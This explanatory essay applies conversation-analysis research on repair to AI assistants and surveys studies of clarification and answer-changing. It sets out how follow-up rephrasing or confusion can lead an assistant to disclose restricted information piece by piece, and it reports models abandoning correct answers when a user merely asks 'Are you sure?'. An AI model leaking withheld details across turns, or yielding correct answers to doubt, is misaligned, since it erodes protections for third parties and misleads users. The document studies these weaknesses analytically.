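# Conversational repair in AI assistants and how it can weaken safety behaviour

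## What is conversational repair, and how could it work against an assistant's safety rules?

Conversational repair is how speakers deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. For example, someone says "what?" and the other person repeats the sentence, or someone says "no, I meant the other one" and the two go back to fix the misunderstanding. AI assistants such as ChatGPT have learned versions of these habits, which sometimes conflict with the rules that require them to withhold some information.

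OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, includes a small example of this. A user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and the assistant gives the contact details of the mayor's office. The user then says they meant her personal cell phone number. In the response OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant apologises, says it can't provide private contact information, and offers the public office details. It adds that if the user explains why they want to reach the mayor, it can help them do so through official channels.

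The user's second message is a normal conversational move. The first request was ambiguous, the assistant took it one way, and the user said which way they had intended it. The assistant should still refuse, because the privacy rule depends on what kind of number it is, and the correction has removed any doubt about that. OpenAI also treats refusing the first request on privacy grounds as a violation. The assistant should therefore answer the first request and decline the second, even though only one clarifying sentence separates them. OpenAI places the privacy rule at what it calls root level, so neither users nor developers who build on the model can override it.

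The mayor example comes from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but found that the new one puts somewhat more emphasis at root level on not exposing private personal information.

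### The parts of a repair

The vocabulary of repair comes from conversation analysis, which the sociologist Harvey Sacks developed with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They transcribed recordings of ordinary talk and studied them turn by turn. In their scheme, a repair has a trouble source (the piece of talk that somebody treats as the problem), an initiation (the signal that it needs fixing) and a completion (the fix). Suppose Priya says she left her umbrella at the bank, Tom asks "Which bank?", and Priya answers "The one on Mill Street." The words "the bank" are the trouble source, Tom's question is the initiation, and Priya's answer is the completion. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that Reddit users often start repairs and often leave them unfinished.

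Either party can signal the problem and either can fix it, which gives four types of repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) describes them for language model researchers.

| Who signals the problem | Who fixes it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | "See you Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday." |
| The listener | The speaker | "She's moving to Perth." "Where?" "Perth." |
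| The speaker | The listener | "I ran into, oh, what's his name, the plumber." "Dennis." |
| The listener | The listener | "The film starts at six." "Seven." |

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) found that speakers mostly repair their own talk (the first two rows), even when somebody else has pointed out the trouble. By "preference" they meant a feature of how turns and sequences fit together, not anyone's motives. Applied to an assistant, the pattern means that when a user is puzzled by something the assistant wrote, the assistant is expected to fix it.

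Analysts also classify repair by its position relative to the trouble source. Tom's "Which bank?" comes in the very next turn, so it is in second position. A third-position repair occurs if Priya asks Tom whether he enjoyed the Turner, Tom says he gave up after two chapters, and Priya says "No, I meant the exhibition." She could only discover the misunderstanding from Tom's reply, and she then corrects his interpretation. The user who wrote back about the mayor's personal number made the same kind of repair. The assistant could have prevented this by asking in second position which number the user wanted, or by offering a candidate understanding, a guess such as "You mean her office line?" that the user could confirm or correct. In OpenAI's example, it instead answers the permissible reading, as most people would.

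Schegloff explained in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that the field says "repair" rather than "correction" because the trouble need not involve any error that an outsider could establish. An accurate sentence becomes a trouble source as soon as somebody treats it as one. This matters for safety because the same is true of a proper refusal.

### Refusal and safe completion

An assistant can withhold something in two ways. OpenAI names both in its exceptions to following instructions, where it says some categories of request call for "refusal or safe completion". In a refusal, the assistant turns the request down and may offer something else. For example, if a user asks for the full lyrics of a song still in copyright, the assistant says it can't provide them and asks whether the user would like an analysis of the themes.

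In a safe completion, the assistant helps as far as the rules allow and leaves out the harmful detail. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for a list of everyone who works at a company, with their emails, home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. In the compliant reply, the assistant withholds the private items and suggests a workable way to start the partnership. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as a violation. For information with both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI similarly asks the assistant to give neutral facts without the step-by-step instructions or calculations that would raise the risk.

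When the user writes back after a bare refusal, there is almost nothing to ask about except the refusal itself. A safe completion contains several paragraphs on the topic, and any sentence in them can become a trouble source. The natural way to clarify a general statement is to make it more specific, and the specifics are often what the assistant left out. Safe completions are therefore probably more exposed to repair than refusals are, though this is an inference from how repair works, not a measurement.

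### When the fix is to say more

When a listener says "I don't follow", the speaker is obliged to address the problem. The review article *Repair* describes how a listener who initiates repair opens a small nested exchange, which pauses the main conversation until the two have resolved the problem. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found a system of this kind in all 12 languages they sampled. An assistant that meets the obligation will repeat, rephrase or add to what it said, but a safety rule may require it to add nothing.

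A harmless example is a museum quiz run through an assistant that the museum's developer has instructed to give hints but never the answer. The question is which planet spins tipped over on its side. The assistant hints that it is one of the outer planets, which leaves Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The visitor writes that they don't follow, so the assistant explains that the planet lies beyond Saturn, which leaves two. The visitor is still lost, so the assistant adds that it is the nearer of those two to the Sun. Each reply is something a patient guide would say, and none of them names Uranus, but together they give the visitor the answer. Someone who checked each reply separately for the planet's name would find nothing wrong. Disclosure therefore has to cover whatever a user can take or infer from the replies over the whole conversation.

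When the visitor first said "I don't follow", the assistant could have explained that the outer planets are the ones beyond the asteroid belt. The visitor would then have understood the hint, and all four planets would still have been possible answers. So a request for clarification does not always conflict with a rule. If the user doesn't understand a word or phrase, the assistant can explain it without disclosing anything new. But if the user is confused because the answer leaves something out, rewording won't help, and the assistant can honestly do little more than explain that it has left something out and will continue to do so.

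### What a follow-up can do

An assistant can easily confuse these cases because the user's wording is similar in each. Sorting them by what the user's message does makes them easier to tell apart.

Users sometimes ask a follow-up because they did not understand the answer. The quiz visitor who asks what "outer" means has not changed the request or said anything about themselves. The assistant should give them a clearer version of what it has already said, at the same level of detail.

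Other follow-ups supply new information, which can rightly change the answer. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a child, gets a refusal, and explains that a "child" in computing is a process started by another program. This is a benign clarification, and the assistant should drop its mistaken refusal. New information can also turn a request the assistant could meet into one it has to decline, as it did with the mayor. Sometimes it doesn't change the answer. If the Toronto user had explained that they wanted to discuss a planning application, the assistant could have pointed them to the right office, but the personal number would have stayed private. However, an assistant usually cannot check what users tell it about themselves.

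A user can also repeat a declined request in new words. Only the phrasing has changed, so if the first answer was right, the second should match it.

A user may do several of these in one message. Someone who writes "I don't understand why you can't just tell me which planet it is" is both expressing confusion and repeating the request. The wording alone isn't enough to tell these apart, because "no, I meant" can introduce a real correction or the same request again.

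In *ChatGPT gave out my address and phone number*, journalist Matt Novak describes an informal trial that illustrates two of these functions. He asked several chatbots for his own number. He gave Anthropic's Claude new information, saying that Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it, but Claude still refused. With Perplexity he repeated the request, and it kept refusing, although it had readily given him his username on the messaging service Signal. According to the headline, ChatGPT did give out his details. The trial covers one man and one phone number, so it can't establish a rate, but it does show that follow-ups don't automatically get an assistant to comply.

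Most users who do any of these things are sincere. People under-specify what they want and misread what they get, and a terse refusal often doesn't show which part of the request caused it, so it is reasonable to rephrase the request and try again. An assistant that treated every follow-up with suspicion would fail the programmer and the museum visitor in order to guard against a few others. But a user's sincerity doesn't settle whether the assistant should comply. The person asking for the mayor's cell number may have an excellent reason, and the mayor still has a claim to her privacy.

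### The conjecture

The conjecture is that assistants treat these three kinds of follow-up (confusion, new facts and rewording) alike, and disclose more as a result. Either part could be true without the other. An assistant might respond to all three in the same way but disclose nothing more after any of them, which would protect the mayor but leave the programmer stuck. Or it might tell them apart well and still disclose more, for instance because it accepts any new facts the user gives.

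No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly using the categories of conversation analysis. A direct test would start many conversations with the same restricted request and the same first reply, vary only what the follow-up does, and score disclosure over the whole exchange. It would also need a comparison group in which the user simply asks again, because assistants' replies are partly random and a second attempt can succeed by chance. If an assistant complied one time in twenty, independently at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Attempts within one conversation are not independent, since the model's input includes its earlier refusal, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

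The closest thing to a test used maths word problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models about 5,100 of them, roughly half of which were unsolvable as posed. They followed up each answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by asking the same question but naming the model's answer, and by suggesting that the answer should be a different number. A model got an unsolvable problem right if it declined to give a figure, so those problems are a rough stand-in for withholding.

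Some of the models abandoned a correct "can't be answered" when the user followed up. OpenAI's GPT-4o switched to a wrong response in 10 to 14 per cent of these cases, although it kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers to the solvable problems. A DeepSeek model switched in 11.6 per cent of cases when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and in 30.7 per cent when the user proposed a number. Microsoft's Phi-4 switched in at most 3.6 per cent of cases after either of the first two follow-ups, but in 22.6 per cent after the third.

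The kind of follow-up mattered a lot for some models and very little for others, which is some evidence against the idea that assistants in general treat all follow-ups alike. But the test covers much less than the conjecture does. All three follow-ups challenge an answer, and none reports a failure to understand or tells the model anything new about what the user wants or why. The models also had a different reason to decline, since the problems were unsolvable rather than restricted. A model that gives in on an unsolvable problem has to make up a number, but it may provide true information if it gives in on a restricted request.

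## How do people respond to signs of confusion, and what do they do when they must hold something back?

How a speaker responds to a listener's confusion depends largely on how precisely the listener identifies the problem. "What?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. "Who?" shows that the problem is a reference to a person, and "You mean the plumber?" offers an answer to confirm. In their 1977 paper, Schegloff and colleagues ordered such signals from weak to strong and found that listeners prefer the stronger ones. People break off a weak signal halfway to replace it with a stronger one, and if one signal fails, they try a stronger one. In one recording, a speaker mentions a cousin who teaches "there". The listener asks where, hears that it is Columbia, asks "Columbia?", and then tries "You mean Manhattan?" The guess is wrong, but it reveals what each of them had in mind.

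That ordering rested on English data. Dingemanse and colleagues checked it against 48.5 hours of informal talk among family and friends in their 12 languages, which ranged from Dutch and Mandarin to Siwu, a language of Ghana, and Argentine Sign Language. They counted 2,053 repairs that listeners started, about one every 1.4 minutes. Averaged across the languages, three types of signal made up 92 per cent of cases.

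| Type of signal | Example | Usual fix | Average length of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Say it again | 3.7 characters |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeat or clarify that part | 10.4 characters |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirm or correct | 13.0 characters |

Listeners chose the most specific signal they could, although "huh?" would have taken less effort. In the statistical model, the chance of an open request such as "huh?" was 39 per cent with no noise or distraction, 78 per cent with background noise, and 76 per cent when the listener was busy with something else. It fell below 20 per cent when the listener had already asked once and had to ask again. "Huh?" is therefore often a sign that somebody didn't hear, and a listener who is still lost after the first fix will usually say more about what the problem is.

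Dingemanse and colleagues also measured the effort that repair takes. The more specific the signal, the more of the work the listener did and the shorter the speaker's answer was compared with the original turn. On average, the signal and the fix together were about as long as the turn they repaired. So people generally respond to confusion by repeating a phrase or saying "yeah" and moving on, rather than giving a long explanation. But length is a poor guide to how much a speaker reveals, since a two-word answer can contain the one fact that mattered.

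### Repeating and elaborating

The simplest fix is to repeat what was said. In one of the 1977 examples, someone asks "Have you ever tried a clinic?", the other person says "What?", and the first speaker repeats the question word for word. The other person sighs and says no, which suggests that hearing may not have been the problem.

Speakers often elaborate when a listener queries a phrase, treating the question as an invitation to fill in the background. In one recording, a man says he is working through the Amfat Corporation. His listener asks "The who?", and he repeats the name and adds that it is a holding company, though the listener had asked only for the name. In another, a student says she and her friends played basketball in the gym, and her listener asks "In the gym?" A yes would have been enough, but she adds that it was like group therapy, that half of last term's group was there,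 and that they were just playing around.

Some questions that look like repair can only be answered with new information. When a woman hears that some people are having a garage sale and asks "Where?", the speaker has to supply a street. When another hears that Sibbie's sister had a baby boy and asks "Who?", the speaker repeats "Sibbie's sister". Schegloff and colleagues put questions like "Where?" in a separate class because they ask about something the earlier turn didn't include. The two classes use almost the same wording, so a speaker has to compare the question with what they said to know whether repeating it will be enough.

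### When a question is really an objection

A listener may also say "what?" after hearing every word. Drew (1997), in *'Open' Class Repair Initiators in Response to Sequential Sources of Troubles*, traced many open requests like this to turns that didn't connect with the talk before them. Drew points out that an open request treats the whole previous turn as the problem, so the speaker has to guess whether the listener missed the words or the point. In one of the 1977 recordings, a speaker assumes the listener missed the point. A woman has suggested that a friend come over and talk, and the friend says that by "talk" she means get drunk. The woman says "What?" The friend justifies the remark rather than repeating it, saying "It's Saturday."

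Signals of trouble are also a polite way to lead into disagreement, and Schegloff and colleagues observed that people regularly use and hear them as a warning that it is coming. In *Other-initiated repair in English*, Kendrick (2015) collected 227 cases of repair started by listeners, and also found a substantial proportion of others in which the speaker used the same forms to do something else, such as joke.

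When a question may be a disguised objection, people sometimes back down before anyone objects. In a group therapy session, someone asks whether Al is there today and the therapist says "Yeah". Two seconds later somebody asks "He is?" with a laugh, and the therapist changes the answer to "Well he was." In another conversation, a woman says it is about three o'clock. Her companion asks what time it is, is told "Three, isn't it?", and says they thought it was earlier. The woman replies, "Oh, two. Sorry," although her companion never named another time. The transcript shows only that she changed her answer after mild doubt, so she may have looked at a clock or remembered something.

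When a listener signals confusion, the speaker can respond by confirming what they said. The listener has a right to some response, but repair doesn't require the speaker to change the original statement. In one exchange, a radio host says that people talk about the president as a teacher. The caller asks "As a teacher?", the host says "Yes", and the caller accepts it.

### "No, I mean ..."

When a reply shows that the listener misunderstood, the speaker can correct them with a third-position repair. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, found that these repairs draw on four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker opens with "no" or "oh", and may then accept an apology or excuse if the listener has just made one. Next, the speaker rejects the misunderstanding and says what they meant, usually beginning with "I mean". Speakers often leave some parts out. In one example,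 a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters, and she tells him she means the roads.

Schegloff found that speakers who have been misunderstood usually contrast what they meant with what the listener understood, reword what they said, give specific examples, or explain why they said it. They seldom just repeat themselves more clearly. A radio host uses both rewording and examples with a caller who has become afraid of driving over bridges. The host asks what the caller is afraid of, and the caller doesn't know. The host then rewords the question, asking what kind of fear it is, and makes it easier to answer by offering possibilities, such as driving off the edge or getting hit.

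People can also make an answer clearer by leaving information out. During a hurricane, a civil defence director asks his engineer about the weather, and the engineer gives him estimated gusts, sustained wind speeds and a forecast duration. The director asks again, this time whether it is raining or windy. The engineer mutters that this is what he said, then tells him that it's windy and raining. The director had trouble with the technical detail, and the engineer repaired the answer by removing it.

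Third-position repair also gives the listener a second chance to respond, now to the corrected version. This is powerful because the speaker has the main say over what they meant. A high school student phones a radio show about rising juvenile crime in the suburbs and says that these kids don't usually rob to get the object. A page and a half later in the transcript, the host brings up a kid who robs a store and escapes by car. The student replies that he doesn't mean people who commit major crimes, only school vandalism such as broken windows. Schegloff classes this as a repair of a misunderstanding. The student's new claim is also much smaller than his first one, and we can't tell from the transcript whether he had meant vandalism all along or gave ground when challenged.

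Less often, the listener discovers the misunderstanding another turn later. A visiting researcher asks the person in charge of supplies whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says. She had taken his first question as a request to look up a date, and realised from his second that he wanted a calendar. Schegloff had only a handful of such cases and advised caution about them.

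### Giving ground to get an answer

Silence can have much the same effect as these spoken responses. In *Pursuing a response*, Pomerantz (1984) studied speakers who assert something to a person who ought to know whether it is true, but who only looks blank or says "uh" or "well". The speaker can drop the matter, draw a silent conclusion, or pursue a response. Pomerantz argues that speakers who pursue one treat the missing answer as a sign that the listener has some problem in responding, and choose a remedy based on what they think the problem is. They clarify if the listener may not have understood, check the facts they assumed if the listener may not share them, and can take a different position if the listener may disagree.

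*Pursuing a Response by Repairing an Indexical Reference* (Bolden, Mandelbaum and Wilkinson, 2012) gives a short example of the last remedy, taken from Pomerantz's work on agreement. Someone asks whether there is a good cook at a certain place. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the questioner reverses the expected answer by asking "Nothing special?", and the other person agrees that there isn't.

A speaker can easily misjudge why a listener hasn't responded. Bolden and colleagues collected cases in which the speaker clarifies a word that was already clear. On a child protection helpline, an officer asks a mother about her son's drinking and when "it" started. After just over a second the officer adds "the drinking", but the mother begins her answer at almost the same moment, so she can't have needed the explanation. She was apparently trying to remember. In another case, Karen complains to her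 friend Ben about the language in a television programme. He says nothing, so she spells out which phrase she meant. He says "Oh right" without agreeing, she argues the point further, and after another silence she backs down, saying "I didn't think anyway." She had treated Ben's reluctance to agree as a problem of understanding.

Bolden and colleagues see an advantage for the speaker in clarifying a word when a response is missing. It gives the other person another chance to respond without drawing attention to the missing response, and it blames the delay on the speaker's own wording, so neither person has to acknowledge a disagreement. However, the speaker may explain things nobody had trouble with.

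Offers and requests follow a similar course. Davidson (1984), in *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals*, examined how speakers reformulate these after an actual rejection or something that might become one, such as a silence or a weak agreement. One of Schegloff's recordings contains a good example. Alice wants to see her old friend Belle and suggests that they have a bite to eat. Belle tells her not to prepare anything. Alice answers that she won't prepare, and that it will just be whatever it is. The meal has shrunk to meet the objection, though the invitation stands. (Belle then says that she didn't mean that. She has lunch plans, and a cup of coffee would be fine.)

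When people revise what they said, they may change only the tone. In one case that Bolden and colleagues discuss, a man asks a friend for the phone number of a golf course, waits about a second, and adds "by any chance?" This makes it easier for the friend to say no, but the man is still asking for the same number, and the friend gives it to him.

Many speakers hold their position when they get no reply. A woman says that some of these kids need a good job and, when nobody responds, says that they should get out and do a little work. Another speaker asks whether something is bothering a companion, waits, demands "Yes or no", waits again, and says "Eh?" before getting a no. The studies of pursuit use selected fragments of talk, so they show that people clarify, soften and back down in recognisable ways, but not how often they do each.

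### Holding back the correction

People also hold back in ordinary conversation. A listener who notices a mistake usually lets the speaker finish, and often waits a little longer, before saying anything. Even then, the listener tends to point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. For example, when a man says he likes the "waiter" over there, his friend, who obviously knows the right word, only asks "Wait-er?", and the man corrects himself to "waitress". In a game of water tag, a boy who has to count to ten skips from six to eleven. Two other children question the "eleven" until he says "seven", and one of them tells him that's better.

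According to Schegloff and colleagues, someone who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, so they normally reply instead. When people do correct each other, they often do so tentatively, with "I think" or "you mean". Direct correction seemed more common between parents and children, and Schegloff and colleagues suggested that this apparent exception might extend to people of any age who are still learning to do something.

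The friend and the children in these examples give the speaker enough help to find the answer, and can see at once whether it worked. People in some jobs are not allowed to give even that much help.

### Interviewers who may not explain

In a strictly standardised survey interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer may repeat the question or say that the word means whatever the respondent takes it to mean, but may not explain it. Suppose the question is whether the household has bought any furniture, and the respondent has bought a lamp. The survey's designers have decided whether lamps count as furniture, but the interviewer can't tell the respondent, who has to guess.

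Interviewers must withhold the definition so that every respondent gets the same interview, not because it is secret. Researchers disagree about whether the rule achieves this. *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) describes the dispute. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione recommended standardisation to reduce the errors that interviewers introduce. Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan argued that it can make answers less accurate, because people need some of the flexibility of conversation to understand questions as the designers intended. Schober and Conrad thought both sides might be right in different circumstances.

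Conrad and Schober tested this in a laboratory and gave an early report in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* (1996). Professional interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys. Some followed the strict rule, while others could explain the terms in their own words, whether or not the respondent asked. The respondents answered on behalf of people in fictional scenarios, so the experimenters knew the correct answer to every question.

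When the scenario clearly fitted the question, nearly all answers were correct under either method. When the fit was doubtful, as with the lamp, respondents were right 28 per cent of the time in the strict interviews and 87 per cent when interviewers could explain. Explanations improved accuracy both when respondents asked for them and when interviewers offered them unasked. However, the interviews with explanation took more than three times as long.

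That gap is for doubtful cases, and the experimenters decided how many of those to include. To find out whether such cases matter in practice, Conrad and Schober (2000) interviewed members of a national sample twice. People changed their answers more often if their second interview was conversational rather than standardised, and their reasons for changing were closer to the official definitions. Conrad and Schober concluded that people misread even plain factual questions often enough to damage the data, and that better wording and pretesting can't easily solve the problem.

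Interviewers who are allowed to explain questions may each explain them differently, which could make answers collected by the same interviewer resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the respondents. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and did not substantially or frequently increase the resemblance. Where there was a slight increase, it didn't cancel out the gain. The evidence on accuracy therefore favours letting interviewers explain, and the remaining argument for the strict rule is mostly about time and money.

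Part of the disagreement is over what should be the same for everyone. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober observe that strict interviewing keeps the wording the same, but people may still understand it differently. They note that conversational interviewing can keep the meaning the same without guaranteeing that interviewers behave alike.

### What takes the place of repair

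Strict interviewers respond to every sign of trouble as if the respondent had said "huh?", by repeating the question. This helps a respondent who missed the question because a lorry went past, but not one who asks "What do you mean by furniture?" That is a restricted request, and it needs a restricted answer about what "furniture" means. Telling respondents to use their own meaning lets the interview continue, but it leaves them without the help they asked for.

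It also hides the resulting misunderstandings. In conversation, people discover them because each reply shows how the last turn was understood, as when the engineer pointed at the shelters. But a respondent who wrongly says "no" to the furniture question sounds the same as one who says it correctly, so neither the interviewer nor anyone who later reads the data sees anything to repair.

Interviewers find the rule hard to keep. In a small sample from one organisation, Conrad and Schober found that interviewers departed from strict technique 20 per cent of the time on average. Some never did, while others gave unscripted explanations when respondents asked. They cite a study of another organisation in which the rate ranged from 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the question. Some organisations let interviewers give definitions and still call the interview standardised. A prepared definition is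 a sensible compromise because it answers the respondent's question without making interviewers improvise.

Police officers in England and Wales must caution suspects in set words, which cover the right to say nothing and the possible harm to their defence if they don't mention something they later rely on in court. Under the official code of practice, officers should explain the caution in their own words if the suspect doesn't seem to understand it. This repair helps the suspect understand, at the risk that some officers will explain the caution badly.

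American trial judges often answer jurors' questions by referring them back to the written instructions, since a badly worded explanation can become a ground for appeal. In the case behind *Weeks v. Angelone* (2000), a Virginia jury had to sentence a man for murder. The jurors asked in writing whether they had to impose the death penalty if they found one of the aggravating circumstances proved, or still had a choice. They did have a choice, but the judge answered by referring them to a paragraph of their instructions that stated this in legal language. The jurors sentenced the man to death, and the US Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority presumed that the jurors had understood the answer, partly because they didn't ask again. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, thought it virtually certain that they had misunderstood.

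## Do assistants repair as people do, and what trained them to?

In ordinary conversation, either person can notice a misunderstanding and raise it, but with an AI assistant this is mostly left to the user. Assistants readily reword, expand and correct their answers on request, but they rarely ask the user questions, and some abandon correct answers when a user merely sounds doubtful. Researchers have measured these habits on ordinary tasks, where the assistant had nothing to withhold, but they know much less about what caused them.

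### Assistants rarely ask

In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) tested how ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, handled small misunderstandings. They told it that Mandy is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, then asked how tall "Mandi" was. It treated "Mandi" as a typing error and said that Mandy was the tallest. When they did the same with Zara and asked about "Sara", it said that it had no information about Sara's height. Either reading was reasonable in both cases, and a person might well have asked which was right, but ChatGPT picked one each time without asking.

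Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how common this is in real use. They compared logs from two sets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Chat, both involving OpenAI's models, with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. They used a language model to label the function of each message and checked its labels against their own on 30 conversations.

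The chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the people who played assistants, so they weren't unusually reluctant to ask. The chatbots' users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns. They also reworded a request or corrected a misunderstanding in 23 per cent of their turns, compared with 7 per cent for users talking to the human assistants. The comparison is rough, because people bring different tasks to a general chatbot.

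Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation and 30 per cent straight after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Failed repairs would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard requests. Some users stopped trying to fix the conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7 per cent of sessions began with a reworded or corrected version of a request from the previous half hour.

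Assistants often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, even when they can recognise the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models caught 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions without that instruction, the models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time, and none asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and the clarifying questions even rarer.

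Failing to notice ambiguity is therefore only part of the problem, though the models were not reliable at recognising it either. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent success came from a readiness to say "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It correctly judged roughly 90 per cent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

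Shaikh and colleagues found a similar gap with a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, on which a model scores by asking a question when one is needed and otherwise just answering. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2 per cent of those that did. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict which requests would lead to trouble, and used its predictions to tell a small Llama model when to ask. That raised the Llama model's score to 54 per cent, so the models can ask if something prompts them to.

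However, the benchmark labels requests as needing a clarifying question by predicting what the user would do next, and the predictor was only moderately accurate. It counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, though many people who type that probably want a list of causes and would find a question annoying.

Users don't always welcome questions from an assistant. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that students in higher-level courses ignored about 70 per cent of the questions that a course assistant asked them. Questions can also have unintended effects. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants wrote follow-up requests in 54 per cent of trials when the assistant had asked no questions, and in 40 per cent when it had first asked clarifying questions. This drop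 may mean that there was less to repair, or that participants had stopped looking for problems. When the assistant's reply contained an error, participants who had answered its questions were less likely to report the error (30 per cent against 38) and more likely to agree with the faulty paragraph.

### When users ask for another version

When an answer is unsatisfactory, users mostly do something more mundane than dispute it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examines 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. One of its categories covers requests to re-explain, simplify or expand an answer, such as "write that in simpler words" and "can you elaborate more on 2". Another covers third-position repairs, such as "i meant Hammett", which a student wrote after ChatGPT mistook the subject of their question.

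Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, searched the same messages for particular phrases and found "explain" 292 times, "rewrite" 56 times, "are you sure" six times and "I don't get" three times. These counts don't measure how often students wanted a simpler or fuller version, because "explain" often opens a new topic and students can ask for more detail without using any of these phrases. In *What the submission does not show* (2026), requests to explain a term made up 43 per cent of students' prompts on three maths tasks, but many of those were first requests, so this figure has the same problem. The phrase counts do suggest that students seldom say they are confused and are more likely to tell the assistant what to do about it.

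People do something similar when they ask "who?" rather than "huh?", but their question shows the speaker what they missed. A student who tells an assistant to "write that in simpler words" specifies what kind of text to produce, and the assistant has to guess which part the student couldn't follow. If the guess is wrong, the student can ask again without social awkwardness, whereas a human tutor might lose patience. A student in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a study of an AI tutor for mathematical proof, liked that it would explain things "in different words until I finally got what was happening". Another said that it never became impatient.

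Assistants usually respond to these requests with a lot of help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) sorts about 14,600 replies to students by how much help they gave. More than half contained a complete solution to the student's task, and another 40 per cent gave a detailed explanation. Hints, prompts and minimal replies together made up less than 5 per cent. A good teacher often holds something back so that the student can find it, as the children in the counting game did, but this assistant hardly ever did.

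Assistants also volunteer more information than people do. Shaikh and colleagues judged that 45 per cent of the chatbots' turns included more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 per cent for the people who played assistants. The comparison covers all turns, not just replies to confusion, but human repair is brief too, with the signal and the fix together about as long as the original remark. A friend who is asked "which one?" gives a name, while an assistant may add some background and offer to compare the alternatives.

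### When users doubt the answer

Pütz and Esposito also asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but ChatGPT said no and gave as proof a multiplication that equals 9797. They then asked two follow-up questions, neither of which contained any mathematical information. When they asked "Are you sure?", ChatGPT apologised and said that the number was prime after all. When they asked whether it was now sure, it apologised again and went back to its first answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication.

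This was one exchange with a model that is now several generations old. Lachenmaier and colleagues later tested five models at scale with the same kind of doubt, using solvable and unsolvable maths problems. In two of their follow-ups they questioned the model's answer, with or without naming it, and in the third they always proposed 36 instead. On the solvable problems, the models' results differed widely.

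| Model | Solvable problems right at first | Right answers kept after a follow-up | Unsolvable problems recognised at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek (70B, distilled) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 18% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of follow-up. Mistral kept 92 per cent of its right answers when the user named the answer, but only about 63 per cent after either of the other two. DeepSeek changed its answers most often after a bare "Are you sure?" and least often when the user proposed 36. In every language that Dingemanse and colleagues studied, people respond to a more specific signal with a more specific fix, but these models showed no such shared pattern.

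DeepSeek's willingness to reconsider did have a benefit, as it corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems. But it didn't have many wrong answers to correct. Out of 1,000 solvable problems it would get about 950 right and 50 wrong. After "Are you sure?" it would lose about 410 of the right answers and gain at most 35. (Some of the losses may be less serious than they look. The scoring rules counted a reply without a final answer as wrong, even if the model was standing by what it had said.)

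GPT-4o had the opposite fault. It kept more than 70 per cent of its wrong answers, as well as nearly all its right ones. A user who notices a mistake and asks GPT-4o if it is sure will usually get the same wrong answer again.

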